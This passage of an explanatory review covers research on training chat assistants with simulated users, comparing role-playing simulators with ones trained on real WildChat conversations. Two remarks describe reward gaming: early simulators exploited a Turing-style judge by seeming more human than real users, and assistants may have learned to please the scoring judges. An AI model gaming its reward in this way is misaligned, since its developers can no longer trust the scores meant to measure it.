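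The advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mainly on problem-solving ability, which this training didn't improve.

The researchers also sorted the requirements by type. Compared with the untrained assistant, the one trained on the human-trained simulator became clearer, more specific and more even-handed. It didn't get significantly better at getting numbers right, writing correct code, or keeping to a required length and format. Keeping to length and format matters for correctors because "cut it to 200 words" is a typical human correction.

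### Larger simulators

Using a stronger model as the role-player hardly helped. The assistant met 57.7% of the requirements with Qwen2.5-14B, 57.5% with Qwen3-14B and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B. Human-trained simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%.

Suh and colleagues conclude that only human-trained simulators benefit from size. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

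The contrast is less sharp than this conclusion implies. The assistant trained on the 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one trained on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 role-player in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the difference is just significant. The same increase in size for human-trained simulators gave 56.8%, while going from 7 to 14 billion gave only 51.9%, which could be chance.

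### Swapping the partners

Testing with people is slow, so Suh and colleagues instead paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. Judges scored the conversations out of 100. The table shows the results, with margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators are easier to satisfy.

| Partner in the test | Untrained | Plain role-player | Real openings | Personas | Human-trained |
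|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New human-trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The columns show which partner each assistant trained with. The last row uses a simulator that none of the assistants trained with. That simulator was trained on other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models.

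The assistant trained on the human-trained simulator has the highest score in every row, although its lead when tested with the plain role-player is within the margin of error. The assistants trained on role-players do well with role-players but fall behind with human-trained simulators. Earlier studies often tested an assistant with the same simulator it had trained on, which would have hidden this weakness.

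Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a practical stand-in for tests with people, but the evidence for this is mixed. The assistant that did best with people also scored highest. But with the human-trained simulator as the partner, the assistant trained on the plain role-player scored 12 points above the untrained one, while people saw no difference between those two. One possible reason is that the scores appear to come from the same two judges as the reward. An assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would keep that advantage with any partner. WildBench, which uses different judges, came closer to the human result, at 55.4%.

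People also compared only three assistants, too few to show that simulators' rankings generally match people's. Testing an assistant with a different simulator is a good way to detect whether it has adapted to the first one, but it gives weaker evidence that people will notice an improvement.

### Is a predictable partner the problem?

Suh and colleagues explain this as overfitting to a narrow and predictable partner. Because the user determines what follows each reply, an assistant trained with a role-player who nearly always responds politely and clearly practises on a small range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get annoyed, which leads to conversations unlike those the assistant practised on. Each weak reply can then make the next turn harder.

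If this is right, the damage should grow over a conversation, and it did. Two assistants tested with the human-trained simulator both scored lower in longer conversations, but the one trained on a role-player with real openings declined faster. When the partner was that role-player, the gap between them stayed about the same as conversations got longer. In the user study, the advantage of the assistant trained on the human-trained simulator also tended to grow over the turns, although the intervals for single turns are wide.

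The assistant trained with personas, however, beat the one trained on real openings alone in only 51.0% of comparisons, well within the margin of error. If a lack of variety were the main problem, personas should have helped a good deal, though a handful of invented ones may not be varied enough, or may vary in the wrong ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users. As a first step towards narrowing it, the paper takes a different approach and combines pairs of simulators that reproduce different parts of real users' behaviour.

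Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. They gave it real WildChat conversations, cut off after one of the user's messages, and rewarded only its next reply. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained on a role-player and tied with the one trained on the human-trained simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons with a margin of 2.8 points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from practice on real messages, with the simulator's reactions adding little.

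WildBench favours this method because the test has the same format as the training. In the tests with swapped partners, the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator. But people never compared the two assistants, so we don't know whether they would notice the difference.

The role-players also almost never ended a conversation, whereas the human-trained simulator usually stopped when the real person had. Much of the training with role-players must therefore have been on turns that a satisfied user wouldn't have taken. This is a lack of realism, which is different from being predictable.

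### A role-playing user that did help

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini simulating the user. They had 201 people write the same three kinds of text, each with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained assistant than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time.

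The difference may lie in the reward. Wu and colleagues scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. A reply scored well if the final text was close to a target document, the user had little to read, and a judge found the exchange engaging. This encouraged the assistant to ask questions. On a separate test, a version trained on coding tasks asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked for unnecessary clarification more often, answering 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

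Learning to ask questions is a large change in behaviour, and it may hold up better than smaller improvements when an assistant trains with unrealistic simulated users. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also differed in their models and in how they collected people's ratings. Wu and colleagues tried only one kind of simulator, so a human-trained one might have worked even better. Their result shows that training with role-playing simulated users can produce an assistant people prefer.

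### Simulators with Turing rewards

Later work in 2026 has tried to make simulators more like people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, base their reward on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A large model reads a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The simulator's reward is

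r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 is there because early versions of the simulator learned to exploit the judge by seeming more human than the real user.

Wang and colleagues then had 360 people make the same kind of choice. In chatbot conversations, people took the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time (±5 points). A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulated messages may still have looked slightly more human than real ones. A simulator with only ordinary fine-tuning reached 49%. On Reddit discussions, the Turing reward raised the rate from 41% to 50%.

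Wang and colleagues had people judge the simulator's messages, but they trained no assistant on the simulator and leave that to future work. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to match users' underlying states of mind, and its evaluation also had people assess the simulator's own responses.

A language model may also be a poor judge of whether simulated users sound natural. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained simulators with several rewards for sounding natural and measured how many conversations fooled at least one of three AI detectors. Without such a reward, 42.0% did. With a language model as the judge, only 14.0% or 24.5% did, depending on how it scored the conversations. Using a small detector, retrained repeatedly on the simulator's latest output, raised the figure to 71.8%. The Turing reward also relies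 on a fixed judge, but Wang and colleagues' tests with people suggest that it avoided the worst of this problem.

Gul and colleagues also tested the human-trained simulator from Suh and colleagues' experiment. It conveyed 60.7% of what the user was supposed to want, and only 14.1% of its conversations were natural and faithful enough to count as valid. A simulator can apparently be useful for training despite many faults. Starting from real first messages probably helped, since real users in this test conveyed 56% of their requirements in the first message. For Gul and colleagues' own simulator, 46.2% of conversations were valid, but they evaluated only its conversations, so its value for training assistants is unknown.

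### Simulators with private reactions

Users often keep their opinion of a reply to themselves. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private reaction before each message, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the user has a complaint. The training examples came from WildChat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the reactions from what users typed next. On 909 conversations that people themselves had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated at about 0.4 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players.

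The private rating can also replace the separate judge as the source of the reward, which more than halves the computing needed. Naous and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter assistants in this way and tested them on WildBench, with Gemini as the judge and no human participants. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. Training on a role-player raised this to 39.8%, training on an ordinary human-trained simulator to 40.6%, and training on the simulator with private reactions and its own ratings to 41.4%.

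Naous and colleagues describe these results as consistent with Suh and colleagues' findings. Both studies found an advantage for human-trained simulators, but its size differed greatly. Replacing a role-player with an ordinary human-trained simulator added 0.8 points in Naous and colleagues' study. For the same starting model, Suh and colleagues found a gap of 5.1 points between the human-trained simulator and the role-player with real openings. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and rewarded every turn, either of which might explain the difference. The advantage of human-trained simulators may therefore depend heavily on the rest of the training.

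In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used reactions that people had reported themselves and trained their simulator to show 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, including hidden standards, changing requirements and refusal to clarify. They then trained agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools) with either this simulator or GPT-5.5 playing the user. The agents trained with the new simulator did better with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is another swapped-partner test, so it is again unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

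Human data also has to suit the task. When Zhou and colleagues simulated airline and retail customers, a simulator trained on WildChat scored 62.0 for realism, compared with 76.0 for the best role-player.

### How far this applies to correctors

The simulator that worked in Suh and colleagues' study had learned from hundreds of thousands of real conversations, so their results don't show that a model can learn from its own feedback alone. Human data made the synthetic messages useful, as it did for the simulator of comments on database queries. The practical advantage is that chat logs accumulate through ordinary use, so nobody has to pay annotators to write critiques.

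Critiques are also a small part of what such a simulator learns to write. Naous and colleagues count 14% of users' follow-up messages in WildChat as criticism of the assistant's reply. A simulator that matched this rate would write about 0.6 critiques per full five-turn conversation. The assistant would otherwise practise on new requests, questions and added details.

The user study measured only which reply people preferred, so the 58.1% win rate could come from warmer prose rather than better use of criticism. Participants may be better than an automated judge at noticing whether a reply meets their own request, but their comments about natural and engaging writing fit warmer prose at least as well as better use of criticism.

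The study's design would make a closer test fairly easy. Both assistants answered the same message after the same conversation, and 283 people each sent at least four follow-ups, for a total of more than 1,100 messages. Many of these probably asked for changes to a draft. Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants, so they could run each one on the saved drafts with and without the person's comment. The revisions would still be hard to score, like other open-ended writing.
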